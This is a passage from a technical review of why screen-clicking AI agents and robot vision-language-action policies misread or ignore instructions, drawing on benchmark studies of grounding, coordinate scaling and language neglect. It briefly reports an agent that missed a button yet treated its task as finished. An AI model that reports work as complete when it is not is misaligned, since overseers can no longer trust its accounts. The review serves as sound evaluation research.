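Correctly scaling the click coordinates back up cannot restore the detail lost when the screenshot was shrunk. An icon 24 pixels wide on the full-size screen is less than 10 pixels wide in the image the model sees.

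| | In the model's image | On the full-size screen |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the icon | 9.5 pixels | 24 pixels |
| From its center to its edge | 4.8 pixels | 12 pixels |
| A 5-pixel error by the model | 5 pixels | 12.6 pixels |

An error of 5 pixels to the side therefore misses the icon.

Claude Code handles the scaling itself and has no setting for the target size. If a control is too small for the model to read, Anthropic recommends enlarging it in the application. Developers who build their own harness have to do the conversion themselves. According to Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026), the company's servers shrink any image above a certain size without notifying the harness, which may then interpret the model's coordinates on the wrong scale. The limit for the Claude 4.6 models is 1.15 million pixels, and an ordinary 1920 by 1080 screenshot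 has 2.07 million. Anthropic calls this mismatch in scale the main cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions and recommends that developers shrink the image themselves so that they know the scaling factor.

Macs can require one more conversion because their screenshots often have twice as many pixels in each direction as the coordinate system used for clicks. In that case, the harness has to halve the result above and click at (567, 378).

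### A miss that belongs to the harness

The same mistake can occur in the software that runs a benchmark. When Jahin and Parvez (2026) tested GPT-5 on ScreenSpot-Pro in *GUI-PRIMITIVES*, the model's coordinates did not fit the full-size images because the provider had shrunk the images before the model received them. The researchers changed their software to shrink each image to a known size first and convert the coordinates afterwards.

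This correction affected about 1,500 of the 1,581 ScreenSpot-Pro records for GPT-5 and 1,297 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other 284 Sonnet requests had originally failed because the image files were too large, so every answer Sonnet gave in the first run seems to have needed converting. These counts include all answers on the wrong scale, whether or not the correction turned them into hits.

The numbers in the paper's example of the problem don't match its explanation. The image measures 3840 by 2160 pixels, the target's box runs from (1774, 1586) to (2113, 1618), and GPT-5 answered (662, 541). Jahin and Parvez say this answer fits an image shrunk to 1,024 pixels on its longer side. Scaling back up from that size multiplies the coordinates by 3.75, which puts the click at about (2483, 2029), far outside the box. To land inside the box, the factor would have to be between about 2.93 and 2.99,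 which corresponds to an image roughly 1,300 pixels wide. Either the provider used a different size or the model missed, and we can't tell which from the coordinates alone.

If a benchmark skips the conversion, it counts the harness's error as the model's. In the MacBook example, a model that answers (450, 300) has found the exact center of the icon, but software that compares this answer with a box around (1134, 756) records a miss. The model then gets the same score as one that picked the wrong icon.

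Jahin and Parvez built a benchmark of 994 instructions that depend on spatial relations, such as "left of" and "right of". On its real screenshots, six of the seven models in their detailed comparison scored exactly zero. One of the six, OS-Atlas, was designed for screens and scored 85.1% on ScreenSpot-v2, an easier benchmark, in Xie and colleagues' comparison. The targets in Jahin and Parvez's screenshots are tiny, with a median of 0.05% of the image, which probably explains much of the difference. But a remaining conversion error would also produce zeros, and Jahin and Parvez report coordinate anomalies in some models, so these results deserve a similar check.

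### Choosing an element and locating it

A model can pick the right element and still write the wrong coordinate. To separate these two steps, Jahin and Parvez paired each instruction with another that used the same screenshot but the opposite relation, such as left instead of right, so that the correct target switched from one candidate to the other. Depending on the relation, 60% to 92% of the clicks landed on neither candidate. Clicks that did land on a candidate hit the correct one 82% to 90% of the time for left and right, above and below, nearness and position in a list. For "inside" and "hidden", which the researchers tested only on artificial screenshots, they hit the correct one about 55% of the time, little better than guessing.

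Jahin and Parvez then put numbered marks on the two candidates and asked for a number instead of a coordinate. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 30% to 87%, which suggests it understood most of the instructions but couldn't find where to click. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy rose only from 31% to 40%. Jahin and Parvez suggest it already used similar reasoning without the marks. But random guessing between two marks would score 50%, so something else must have gone wrong, perhaps in the format of its answers.

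Asking for more reasoning did not help Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the only model on which this was tried. It named the relation correctly but then gave the wrong coordinate, which is a slip in Norman's terms.

A grounding model can click the wrong element when several look alike. One OSWorld-G instruction is to close the top notification bar on a screen with several close buttons, and only the layout shows which button is meant. *MEGA-GUI* (Kwak, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a bias that a grounding model can acquire in training. If three dots opened the settings in most of the programs it has seen, the model may click three dots even when the current program uses a gear.

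*MatToolBench* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows how such errors can accumulate. It tests agents on materials science software, including Avantage, which analyzes X-ray measurements and has many similar icons in its toolbars. In one task, an agent had to arrange two spectra for comparison. Each click on the wrong icon opened another data grid. By step 40 the agent had opened 19 grids, and it ran out of steps without selecting both spectra.

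Wu and colleagues inspected runs by this agent, which used the model Doubao-seed-1-8. They found at least one grounding error in about 30% of the runs that involved clicking, and the agent corrected itself in half of these cases. A more specific description can prevent some errors of choice. Anthropic suggests adding a position and a color, as in "the blue Submit button in the bottom-right of the form".

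### A screen that changes before the click

A coordinate records where the target was when the harness took the screenshot. If a banner then loads at the top of the page and pushes everything down by 60 pixels, even a perfectly aimed click will hit whatever has moved into the target's old position.

Slow agents leave more time for this to happen. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2026) timed two agents, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 tasks from the desktop benchmark OSWorld. On one task, Agent S2 took 50 steps and more than 40 minutes, averaging at least 48 seconds per step. Much of that time passes between the screenshot and the click, while the planner works out what to do.

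Agents can save time by performing several actions from one screenshot, but Abhyankar and colleagues warn that new content may appear and invalidate the later actions. The number of actions an agent can safely take from one screenshot depends on the program. For each of OSWorld's 369 tasks, Abhyankar and colleagues worked out a short sequence of actions a person could take to complete it. Tasks in the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc averaged 13.2 actions but only 4.5 screenshots, because the sheet mostly stays in place. Tasks in the browser Chrome averaged 5.8 actions and 4.3 screenshots.

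Wu and colleagues give their agents a "wait" action for slow programs, but it helps only if the model recognizes that the screen has not finished updating. A screenshot can also miss part of what is on the screen. Anthropic notes that some web pages open menus drawn by the operating system, which a screenshot of the browser's contents leaves out, so a menu the model has just opened may be missing from the image it receives.

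ScreenSpot-Pro and the spatial-relations benchmark cannot reveal failures caused by a changing screen, because they test models on still images.

### An instruction that gets worse when rewritten

MEGA-GUI, a system by Kwak and colleagues, adds more translation steps before it produces a coordinate. One model narrows the screenshot to a region about 1,000 pixels across. A second model rewrites the instruction to describe what is visible there, so "Share this" might become "the blue Share button in the top-right toolbar". A third model then gives the coordinate in an enlarged image of the region.

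Rewriting an instruction can mislead the grounding model. Given "Save the document", the model may recognize a floppy-disk icon without further help. If the instruction is rewritten as "Click the button labeled 'Save' next to the file name", the model may search for the word "Save", fail to find it and return an error. Rewriting normally has to add details, but this detail is false because the button has no such label. The model therefore fails the original task even though it follows the rewritten instruction correctly.

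Kwak and colleagues describe this as a type of failure and do not count how often it occurs. On average, rewriting helped.

| | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding model alone | 37.1% | 55.7% |
| Added by narrowing the region | +28.5 points | +2.2 points |
| Added by enlarging it | +2.4 points | +1.2 points |
| Added by rewriting the instruction | +5.2 points | +9.6 points |
| Complete system | 73.2% | 68.6% |

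Narrowing the region matters most on ScreenSpot-Pro, where the screenshots are large and the targets small. OSWorld-G has ordinary screens, but its instructions need more interpretation, so rewriting them matters most there.

To narrow the region, the system asks a model where the target is, cuts away the parts of the image farthest from the predicted location, and repeats. If a later prediction falls outside the remaining region, the system widens the view again. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the final region contains the target about 90% of the time, and the grounding model hits the target in 81.4% of those cases. Because the model can't hit a target outside the region, the overall score is the product of the two rates, about 73%.

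Anthropic found no consistent gain from cutting screenshots into fixed tiles, but it recommends a tool that lets the model zoom in on a region it selects. The two are compatible because a zoom guided by the model's first guess at the target's location can keep the target and its surroundings together, while a fixed grid may cut through them.

The system can also check at the start whether the instruction is possible on the current screen. This check caught 68.5% of OSWorld-G's impossible instructions and wrongly rejected 3.3% of the possible ones.

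### Repeating the same miss

Since the agent takes a new screenshot after each click, it should be able to detect a miss and correct it. The agent in the first section that missed VLC's Play button didn't detect its miss and treated the task as finished. Abhyankar and colleagues found a different problem in GTA1, which combines OpenAI's o3 as planner with a small grounding model. The planner detected that nothing had changed, but the grounding model kept missing.

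In one task, GTA1 had to make Bing the default search engine in Chrome. The planner correctly decided to click the list of search engines in the settings and scroll to Bing, but the grounding model returned coordinates near the browser's tabs. The planner wrote that the screen was "still showing the same engines" and requested the click again, with the same result. It stopped requesting the click after 18 such steps, which had taken 27 minutes and cost $8.47. The whole run contained ten loops and 72 wasted steps, and failed at the 100-step limit. In another task, the planner requested a click on the blue Open button in the code editor Visual Studio Code, and the agent used all 100 steps without opening the folder.

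The division of labor between the two models helps explain these loops. The planner receives the history of the task, while the grounding model receives only the current screenshot and the latest described step. If neither has changed, the grounding model will probably return the same coordinate. It also gives no estimate of how reliable that coordinate is. The planner could break the loop by describing the target differently or using the keyboard, but it first has to recognize that the problem was the click's location and not the plan.

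Abhyankar and colleagues report that loops caused by grounding errors wasted 66% of steps in the tasks that GTA1 failed after more than 50 steps. GTA1 attempted 39 tasks, and the figure excludes those it completed or failed sooner. In 23% of all its failures, GTA1 had a correct plan but repeatedly gave wrong coordinates.

The 66% may also include loops with other causes. The researchers counted two neighboring steps as part of a loop if they met at least two of four criteria: the planner's text matched, the text of the action matched, the coordinates were within 50 pixels of each other, and the screenshots were nearly identical. Steps in which the planner repeatedly proposed a bad action could meet these criteria even if every click landed where it should. GTA1 recovered from 54% of the loops, abandoned its approach in 37% and reached the step limit in 9%.

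### Current scores

Grounding has improved quickly since these agents were built. In Kwak and colleagues' 2025 comparison, the best model working alone scored 50.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro. In its September 2026 *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI reported that the model scored 92.7% without tools, compared with 87.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 76.9% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

A score of 92.7% means about one miss in 14 clicks. If an agent had to make ten clicks this difficult, each with an independent 92.7% chance of landing, it would land all ten on the first try only 47% of the time. But most everyday targets are larger than those in ScreenSpot-Pro, and agents can try again after a miss.

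Published scores can also reflect differences between harnesses. *Why your AI Agent keeps misclicking*, by the team behind the grounding model MAI-UI, points out that AI companies rarely disclose the coordinate system, image resolution or zoom tool they used. OpenAI's "no tools" label rules out a zoom tool but doesn't specify the coordinate system or resolution.

OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, is the usual measure for whole tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results as of August 7, ranks an agent from the company Intelligence Indeed first, with 90.2%. That agent can write code as well as click, so it may avoid some grounding. The best single model without this option, Claude Fable 5, scored 86.0% in one run. GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% on the newer OSWorld 2.0 is not comparable because the tasks are different and the score includes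 partial credit.

High scores on common programs do not guarantee success on specialized ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 72.1% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified but only 25% of those that Wu and colleagues set in the windows and menus of materials-science software. It was allowed half as many steps on Wu and colleagues' tasks, and they attribute the low scores partly to missing knowledge of the programs. In another task, the agent that had opened 19 data grids fitted a curve correctly but failed to save the report as a PDF because it chose Print on a computer with no printer installed.

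## From an instruction to a robot's movements

A click needs one point on a screen, while a robot arm needs a steady stream of movement commands. Many current robots get these commands from a single vision-language-action (VLA) policy, with no written plan or tool call between the instruction and the movement. This leaves outsiders fewer intermediate steps to read when something goes wrong.

### How a VLA policy works

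A VLA policy usually has two parts. The *backbone* is a vision-language model, a network first trained on images and text. It converts the camera images and the instruction into internal representations, long lists of numbers. The *action expert*, a second network, converts those representations into an action chunk, a short sequence of motor commands. The robot executes commands from the chunk and takes new images, and the policy then produces the next chunk.

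Two policies with this structure are π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, and GR00T N1.7, from NVIDIA. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with one robot arm. Each LIBERO command has seven numbers, which specify how to move the hand, rotate it and open or close the gripper. π0.5 outputs 10 of these commands at a time, and GR00T N1.7 outputs 16.

Many action experts learn by a method called flow matching. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, describe it as follows. Let *a*₁ be a movement that a person demonstrated and *a*₀ a set of random numbers. In training, the network receives a blend of the two,

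*a*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*a*₀ + *t a*₁,

and learns to predict the difference *a*₁ − *a*₀. When the robot acts, the network starts from random numbers and shifts them in the predicted direction over several small steps. If the right command is 6 centimeters and the random starting value is 2, the difference is 4, and each of ten steps adds 0.4.

The policy receives the images and the instruction at every step, but training compares only its movement with the demonstration. A policy that reproduces the movement from the images alone gets the same score as one that also uses the instruction.

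### How a scene gives away the task

People usually collect robot demonstrations by setting up a scene and performing one task in it many times. If only one scene has a cabinet, and its instruction is always "open the cabinet", the instruction adds no information beyond what is already in the image.

Lian and colleagues show this with Bayes' rule. Let *v* be the images, *ℓ* the instruction and *a* the action. Then

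π(*a* | *v*, *ℓ*) = *p*(*ℓ* | *a*, *v*) *p*(*a* | *v*) / *p*(*ℓ* | *v*).

If a scene always has the same instruction, that instruction has probability 1 whether or not the action is known. Both terms containing *ℓ* on the right equal 1, which leaves

π(*a* | *v*, *ℓ*) = *p*(*a* | *v*).

On such data, the best policy is the same with or without language. A learner could still connect words with objects by comparing scenes, because "milk" is the target in one and "ketchup" in another, but it can fit the data without doing so.

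Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, measure how much a dataset leaves for the instruction to decide. Their *scene entropy* is the average uncertainty about the task that remains once the scene is known. If every task has equally many demonstrations, *K* is the total number of tasks and *K*ₛ is the number that share scene *s*, it equals

*H* = Σₛ (*K*ₛ / *K*) log₂ *K*ₛ.

A scene with one task contributes nothing, since log₂ 1 = 0. The four standard LIBERO suites have 40 tasks and a scene entropy of 0.88 bits. Nearly all of it comes from the LIBERO-Goal suite, whose ten tasks share a scene and contribute (10/40) × log₂ 10 = 0.83 bits.

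To test whether a policy can exploit this, Lian and colleagues trained one with the instructions hidden. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same design trained with the instructions. They repeated the experiment on LIBERO.

| LIBERO suite | Trained with language | Trained without language |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
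| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

The policy without language fails only where several tasks share a scene. It scores 9.8% on Goal, about what it would get by picking one of ten tasks at random.

This experiment shows that most of these tests do not require language, but it does not show that a policy trained with language ignores it. Testing that requires changing the instruction given to a normally trained policy. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, replaced "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with strings such as "xxx", and the robot made almost the same movement. It also reached for the usual spot after they had removed the salad dressing. These are individual examples, but Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, report averages. Without any instruction, π0.5's success rate on LIBERO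 fell from 96.9% to 51.7%, while its predecessor π0's fell from 94.2% to 18.5%. How much a policy relies on language therefore varies widely, even between two versions from the same developer.

### Asking for the milk and getting the ketchup

Nonsense instructions are a weak test of instruction following because there is no right way to obey them. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) instead replaced one valid instruction with another and changed nothing else, a method they call a *scene-preserving instruction intervention*. In a scene where the policy had learned "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket", they asked for the milk, which was also on the table and within reach.

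The simulated test used ten scenes from LIBERO-Object, each with six objects. It included two VLA policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict how a scene will change. The researchers also ran the two VLA policies on a real robot in six more scenes. For each trial, they recorded which object the robot made a committed attempt to reach and whether it completed the task.

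| Policy | Went for requested object | Completed requested task | Went for old target | Completed old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulated | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulated | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| FastWAM, simulated | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA, simulated | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
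| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

All of these policies chose the requested object less often than a robot picking at random among the six, which would be right about 17% of the time. The robots could handle the objects, since most attempts on the old target succeeded, and every object in the simulated scenes also appears in the training data. The instruction named the milk and the motor commands could have moved the robot to it, so in the first section's terms, the information was dropped.

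Other studies had found the same pattern in simulation. For *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) wrote 59 new tasks for existing LIBERO scenes and checked that each was physically possible. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of trials on the 40 original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones. It succeeded in 29.3% of trials when the new instruction changed the object to pick up, but failed in all 260 trials when the instruction changed only the destination, for example from the plate to the stove.

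Fang, Feng and colleagues also tested whether the old, familiar target attracts the robot. They gave three policies new instructions, then removed that object from the scene and repeated the instructions. The share of trials in which the gripper touched the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and task success rose from 20% to 40%. A table with fewer objects is also easier to work on, which could account for part of the gain.

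All of these policies were fine-tuned, meaning they were trained further on data for a particular robot and set of tasks. In LIBERO-Object, that data has one target per scene. The results show what such training tends to produce, and they may not hold for a VLA policy trained on more varied pairings of scenes and targets.

### The instruction still has an effect

The policies in Jiang and colleagues' tests did respond partly to language. The researchers also replaced the instruction with a random sentence and measured how often the robot still completed the original task. For π0.5, success fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on LIBERO-Object and from 98.0% to 11.7% on LIBERO-Goal. When they replaced only the object names with random nouns, such as "cat" or "volcano", success fell less, to 96.6% on Object and 81.5% on Goal. The Goal figure may be high partly because the list of words to replace omitted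 "stove", which appears in some of the suite's instructions.

An instruction can also disturb a movement without redirecting it. When the instruction contained random nouns, π0.5 completed the old task in 96.6% of the LIBERO-Object trials. When the instruction named another object on the table, π0.5 completed the old task in 69.5% of trials and the new one in 11.5%.

To find where the instruction takes effect inside the network, Jiang and colleagues used a *layerwise action lens*. A policy normally converts its internal state into commands only after the last layer of the action expert. The lens applies the same conversion after every layer, at every step of the flow from random numbers to movement. This gives an early estimate of the action, **â**, which the researchers compare with the estimate under the original instruction:

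*D* = (1/*d*) ‖**â**(new instruction) − **â**(original instruction)‖²,

where *d* is the number of values compared. The images, the robot's position and the initial random numbers are the same in both runs, so any difference comes from the instruction.

In all four policies, the estimates changed most with random sentences, less when the instruction named another visible object, and least when it named an absent one. The differences generally grew toward the final steps. *D* measures the size of a change but not its direction, so a large value could mean that the hand moved toward the milk or that it approached the ketchup along a different path. The researchers also used only one successful run per policy, and they never trained the earlier layers to produce usable commands, so the lens gives a rough picture.

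### What a probe can and cannot prove

Perhaps the network loses track of the requested object somewhere along the way. Jiang and colleagues checked this in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that try to read a fact from a network's internal state. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the policy on every pairing of a scene with one of its six objects, which gives 60 cases in simulation and 36 for the real robot.
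2. At each layer, average the internal states that belong to the words of the instruction.
3. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the requested object from this average.
4. Test the classifier on cases it has not seen.

The probes identified the requested object with nearly perfect accuracy both before and after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning does not erase the object's identity from those internal states.

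The probe's success proves little more than that, because the probe reads the internal states for the instruction's own words, one of which is "milk". A probe that only recognizes the word would score as well as one that detects a link between the word and the carton on the table. Even if the link exists, the action expert may not use it. A stronger test would be to replace the internal state for "ketchup" with the one for "milk" and check whether the hand changes course. Jiang and colleagues say that their probes do not show that the policy uses the information or has found the right object in the image.

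They then analyzed *attention*, which lets one part of the network take in information from another. For each input to the action expert, they multiplied the attention it receives by the content it passes on, added up the results over all layers, and calculated the instruction's share of the total. For π0.5, the instruction's share was 26% to 28% on LIBERO, 10% on the real robot and 1.7% on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. For GR00T N1.7, it ranged from about 12% to 23%.

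A small share can still matter, although Jiang and colleagues describe these contributions as weak. Choosing among six objects takes far less information than guiding a hand to one of them. On RoboTwin, where the instruction's share for π0.5 was 1.7%, the policy's success fell from 72.8% to 48.9% when it was given a random sentence.

In one example, when the instruction changed from "tomato sauce" to "BBQ sauce", π0.5's attention from the words for the target stayed on the tomato sauce, and the robot picked it up. This suggests a grounding failure, as when a screen agent names the right icon but clicks another. But this is only one example, and the misplaced attention may have accompanied the wrong choice without causing it.

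The researchers also compared the policy's internal states for the instruction before and after fine-tuning. They split the states into 12 components and calculated how much of each component's variation depends only on the scene and how much only on the requested object. From the second layer onward, fine-tuning made every component depend more on the scene and less on the object. This result is correlational, like the attention results, but it fits the explanation that training on one target per scene teaches the policy to treat the scene as the task.

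### When the scene leaves the task open

If one task per scene is the cause, training on scenes with many tasks should help. Guo and colleagues built RoboFollow for this purpose, with 75 training tasks in six types of scene. Its scene entropy is 3.78 bits, compared with 0.88 for LIBERO. They fine-tuned nine policies on 3,750 demonstrations and tested them at four levels.

The benchmark's *Intent Score* measures whether the robot attempts the right thing at each stage, such as the right object, route or order. Its *Execution Score* measures whether the robot then completes that stage. The table gives π0.5's averages over the benchmark's four groups of tasks, calculated from the published results.

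| Level | What changes from training | Intent | Execution | Intent with the instruction left blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | 92.1% | 90.4% | 14.9% |
| L1 | Objects swap places | 56.0% | 52.8% | 8.0% |
| L2 | The instruction combines familiar attributes in a new way | 38.5% | 35.7% | 14.3% |
| L3 | Both | 36.1% | 33.4% | 12.0% |

On familiar tasks, π0.5's score falls from 92.1% to 14.9% when the instruction is removed, so ambiguous scenes do teach a policy to use language. But the policy learns something narrower than the meaning of the words. π0, the earlier version, scored 98.2% on spatial instructions in the familiar layout and 0.0% after the objects swapped places, as one would expect if it had linked each sentence to a movement toward a fixed part of the table.

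The intent and execution scores stay within about three points of each other, so π0.5 usually finished what it correctly began. The benchmark uses simple objects and familiar movements to keep motor errors rare, and nearly all of the loss occurs when the model chooses what to do.

The researchers also asked 20 questions about objects, colors and positions in one group of scenes. The backbone of the fine-tuned π0.5 answered three correctly. Poor understanding of the picture may therefore explain some of the failures, but about half of the robot's attempts were wrong even when the backbone answered correctly.

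In a small test on a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 trials with instructions from training and 6 of 40 with new ones. The two sets involved different combinations of picking and stacking, so some of the new tasks may have been harder.

### Instructions about how to move

A person may also care how a robot does a task. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *what-level* instructions, such as "put the carrot on the plate", from *how-level* instructions, such as "grasp the carrot by its green end".

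They first tested how-level instructions as corrections. They collected failed attempts by five policies in SIMPLER, a set of simulated tasks, and had a model watch a video of each attempt and write advice on what to do differently. Then they reran each attempt from the same starting position in three ways: with the advice added, with reversed advice added (such as "left" instead of "right"), and with the original instruction but different random numbers for the policy to start from.

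| Policies | Failed attempts | Recovered with new random numbers | With advice | With reversed advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three general policies | 390 | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Two designed to follow instructions better | 294 | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |

Trying again worked better than giving advice, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because the runs with advice kept the random numbers that had already led to a failure. The comparison between good and reversed advice doesn't have this problem, and the difference wasn't clear enough to rule out chance for any of the five policies. When another model guided the policies step by step throughout the task, success fell by 13 points for the general policies and 17 points for the other two, though some of that guidance may have been wrong.

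Park and colleagues suspected the training data, in which a single sentence describes a whole demonstration of the robot reaching, grasping and lifting. They added 272,662 sentences describing what the robot does in each segment and trained the policies on them. They tested a policy by giving it two opposite corrections and checking whether its movements differed in the right direction. Policies trained on the original instructions passed in about 53% of cases, close to the 50% expected by chance, while those trained on the new sentences passed in about 84%. The improvement came from the added text, because the demonstrated movements were the same in both cases.

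The gain was largely limited to the kind of advice in the new sentences, which mostly describe directions of movement. The researchers also built a test, SIMPLER-IN, in which the robot has to meet a condition found only in the instruction. In one task, an invisible barrier blocks one side of a carrot, and the instruction states which side is open. Every robot that moved the carrot had passed over the barrier. In the tasks about which end to grasp and where to place an object, successful attempts met the condition about as often as chance would predict, or less often. These figures are rough because each policy had only 24 attempts per task, but they give no sign that the policies followed such instructions.

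### Reaching for the right object and failing

An earlier study, *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), seems to show the opposite. It tested policies on INT-ACT, a set of 50 simulated tasks with unfamiliar objects, more complex wording and cluttered tables. Its *intention* measure counts a trial as correct if the gripper comes within a small radius of the right object at any moment. A fine-tuned π0 did so in 84.5% of trials, but it grasped the object in only 54.4% and completed the task in 30.4%. The researchers concluded that the backbone gives a policy a good general sense of what to do, but that the policy is weak at carrying it out.

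The intention measure is generous, since a hand that passes near the carrot on its way to something else gets credit. It still gives some information, because Octo, a policy that does not use a vision-language model as its backbone, scored only 31.5% and 41.5% in its two sizes.

The larger difference is in what the researchers changed.

| Test | What is new to the policy | Policy | Right choice | Completed |
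|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT-ACT | Objects, wording or clutter | π0 | 84.5% | 30.4% |
| Jiang and colleagues, simulated | The object requested in a familiar scene | π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% |
| RoboFollow, level L2 | The combination of familiar attributes | π0.5 | 38.5% | 35.7% |

The rows use different policies and different definitions of a right choice and a completed task, so only the broad pattern is comparable.

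The basic scenes that INT-ACT extends contain only the object to move and the place to put it, so a policy can head for the object, such as a carrot, without reading the instruction. Even when the researchers added other objects, the original object usually remained the right one, so following the instruction and following habit led to the same action. Jiang and colleagues made the instruction conflict with habit, and the policies followed habit. In INT-ACT, however, the robot must grasp objects with unfamiliar shapes, while the other two tests use movements it has practiced.

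The findings therefore mostly concern two different losses, one when the policy selects an object and the other when it tries to grasp and place it. In Norman's terms, a robot that reaches for the carrot and drops it has made a slip. A robot that smoothly delivers the ketchup instead of the milk is harder to classify, because there is no written plan to compare with the movement.

Studies disagree about how well a policy understands what to do. INT-ACT's own results in its hardest condition support the later, more pessimistic studies. When the instruction described an object indirectly and the table also held a distracting object, π0's intention score fell to 38.9%. In one example, the researchers asked for the rabbit's favorite vegetable and placed a toy bunny near the carrot, and attempts on the wrong object rose sharply. A high intention score is good evidence of instruction following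 only if something in the scene could lead the policy to do something else.

### Remedies and their gains

The most direct remedy is to add the missing demonstrations. Hou and Zhao trained π0.5 on 56 demonstrations of one new task in a familiar scene, and its success on that task rose from 3.75% to 90%. This shows that the policy can make the movement, but also that it can memorize one more pairing. With demonstrations for five new tasks, success on them rose from 0% to 28% (14 of 50 trials, ten per task). When the researchers trained on those five together with the 40 original tasks, success on the new tasks reached only 4% (2 of 50). The balance of the data seems to matter as well as its content, because the old pairings can outweigh the new ones.

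A second approach changes what training rewards. Lian and colleagues' method, LangForce, trains two branches of the same policy, one that sees only the images and one that also reads the instruction. It then favors large values of

log [π(*a* | *v*, *ℓ*) / *p*(*a* | *v*)] = log *p*(*ℓ* | *a*, *v*) − log *p*(*ℓ* | *v*).

The right side is high when someone watching the movement could guess the instruction better than from the picture alone. If a policy always picks up the ketchup, its movements don't help the observer guess. The success rate rose from 55.2% to 66.5% on four tasks in SimplerEnv, the same simulated benchmark as SIMPLER, and from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa. On a real robot that had to pick up one of four vegetables, it rose from 59.2% to 80.8% (from 71 to 97 of 120 trials).

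The vegetable test is the most relevant because the training data had all four vegetables in the same scene. The other gains are in task success, which can improve for reasons unrelated to language. LangForce did not help when Guo and colleagues tried it on one group of RoboFollow tasks. At level L2, the policy with LangForce had an Intent Score of 18.6%, compared with 31.1% for a similar policy without it.

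Fang, Feng and colleagues leave the policy as it is and adjust its output. They compute one action with the instruction and one without, then exaggerate the difference:

*a* = *a*(without) + ω [*a*(with) − *a*(without)].

Suppose the ketchup is on the left and the milk is on the right. Given only the images, the policy moves the hand 10 centimeters left. With "milk" in the instruction, it moves the hand only 4 centimeters left. The instruction therefore shifts the movement 6 centimeters to the right. With ω = 2, that shift doubles to 12 centimeters, so the hand moves 2 centimeters right. The method helps only if the instruction already shifts the movement in the correct direction, which the action lens could not establish.

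This often helped in their tests. Using a separately trained policy for the action without language raised the share of trials in which π0.5 touched the requested object from 30.8% to 46.3%, and task success from 13.2% to 21.7%. On a real robot, success rose by 17.2 points on average. But Guo and colleagues found that a similar technique, with ω at 1.2, lowered π0.5's Intent Score on familiar RoboFollow tasks from 93.6% to 55.9%. They suggest that when a scene allows many possible tasks, the action a policy produces without an instruction is only a guess, so subtracting it adds noise. Other researchers also leave the policy unchanged, but use a separate verifier to choose among several candidate movements.

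A better backbone has not been enough either. Qwen3-VL-4B answered 19 of the 20 questions about RoboFollow's scenes, far more than π0.5's backbone, but the policy Guo and colleagues built on it had an Intent Score of only 6.3% after the objects swapped places. The knowledge was in the backbone before fine-tuning, but training on demonstrations did not teach the action expert to use it.

When Guo and colleagues trained π0.5 with five phrasings of each instruction instead of one, its Intent Score rose from 41.5% to 53.0% at level L3 but hardly changed at L2. They did not vary how the objects were arranged in training, so a policy can still succeed in RoboFollow training by linking each sentence to a place, just as it can succeed in LIBERO by linking each scene to a task. Demonstrating each instruction in many layouts would remove the sentence-to-place shortcut. Physical Intelligence reports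 that a newer policy, π0.7, follows instructions better after training on more diverse data, but none of these studies tested π0.7.

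## Finding which layer caused a failure

When a robot puts the ketchup in the basket instead of the milk, the result doesn't show whether the policy ignored the instruction or confused the two objects. Longer tasks are harder to diagnose. A desktop agent's failed run may contain a vague request, a misread dialog and two missed clicks, and correcting only one of these might not have made the run succeed.

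Researchers have three main ways to connect a failure with a layer. One is to have a person or a model read the record of each failed run and label what went wrong. This works on any recorded run, but the labeler sees only what happened. A task labeled "missed click" might still have failed if the click had landed.

Another method is substitution, in which researchers replace one layer's output with a correct version and rerun the task with the other layers unchanged. If success rises from 40% to 55%, errors in that layer were lowering success by 15 percentage points, given how well the other layers worked. Jahin and Parvez did this when they let models choose a numbered mark instead of writing a coordinate.

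With fault injection, researchers damage one layer on purpose and measure how far the success rate falls. This shows how much a fault matters when it occurs, but not how often it occurs. If garbled plans ruin every run they affect but occur in only one run in 200, they lower the success rate by half a percentage point.

### Why the labels disagree

Choi and colleagues, whose slide example opened the first section, had a model label the failures of an agent built on GPT-5.4-mini. The four labels are grounding error, hidden operation blindness, *cognitive failure* (such as misunderstanding the goal or stopping too early), and *visual state misunderstanding* (such as mistaking a closed dialog for an open one). A run can have several labels.

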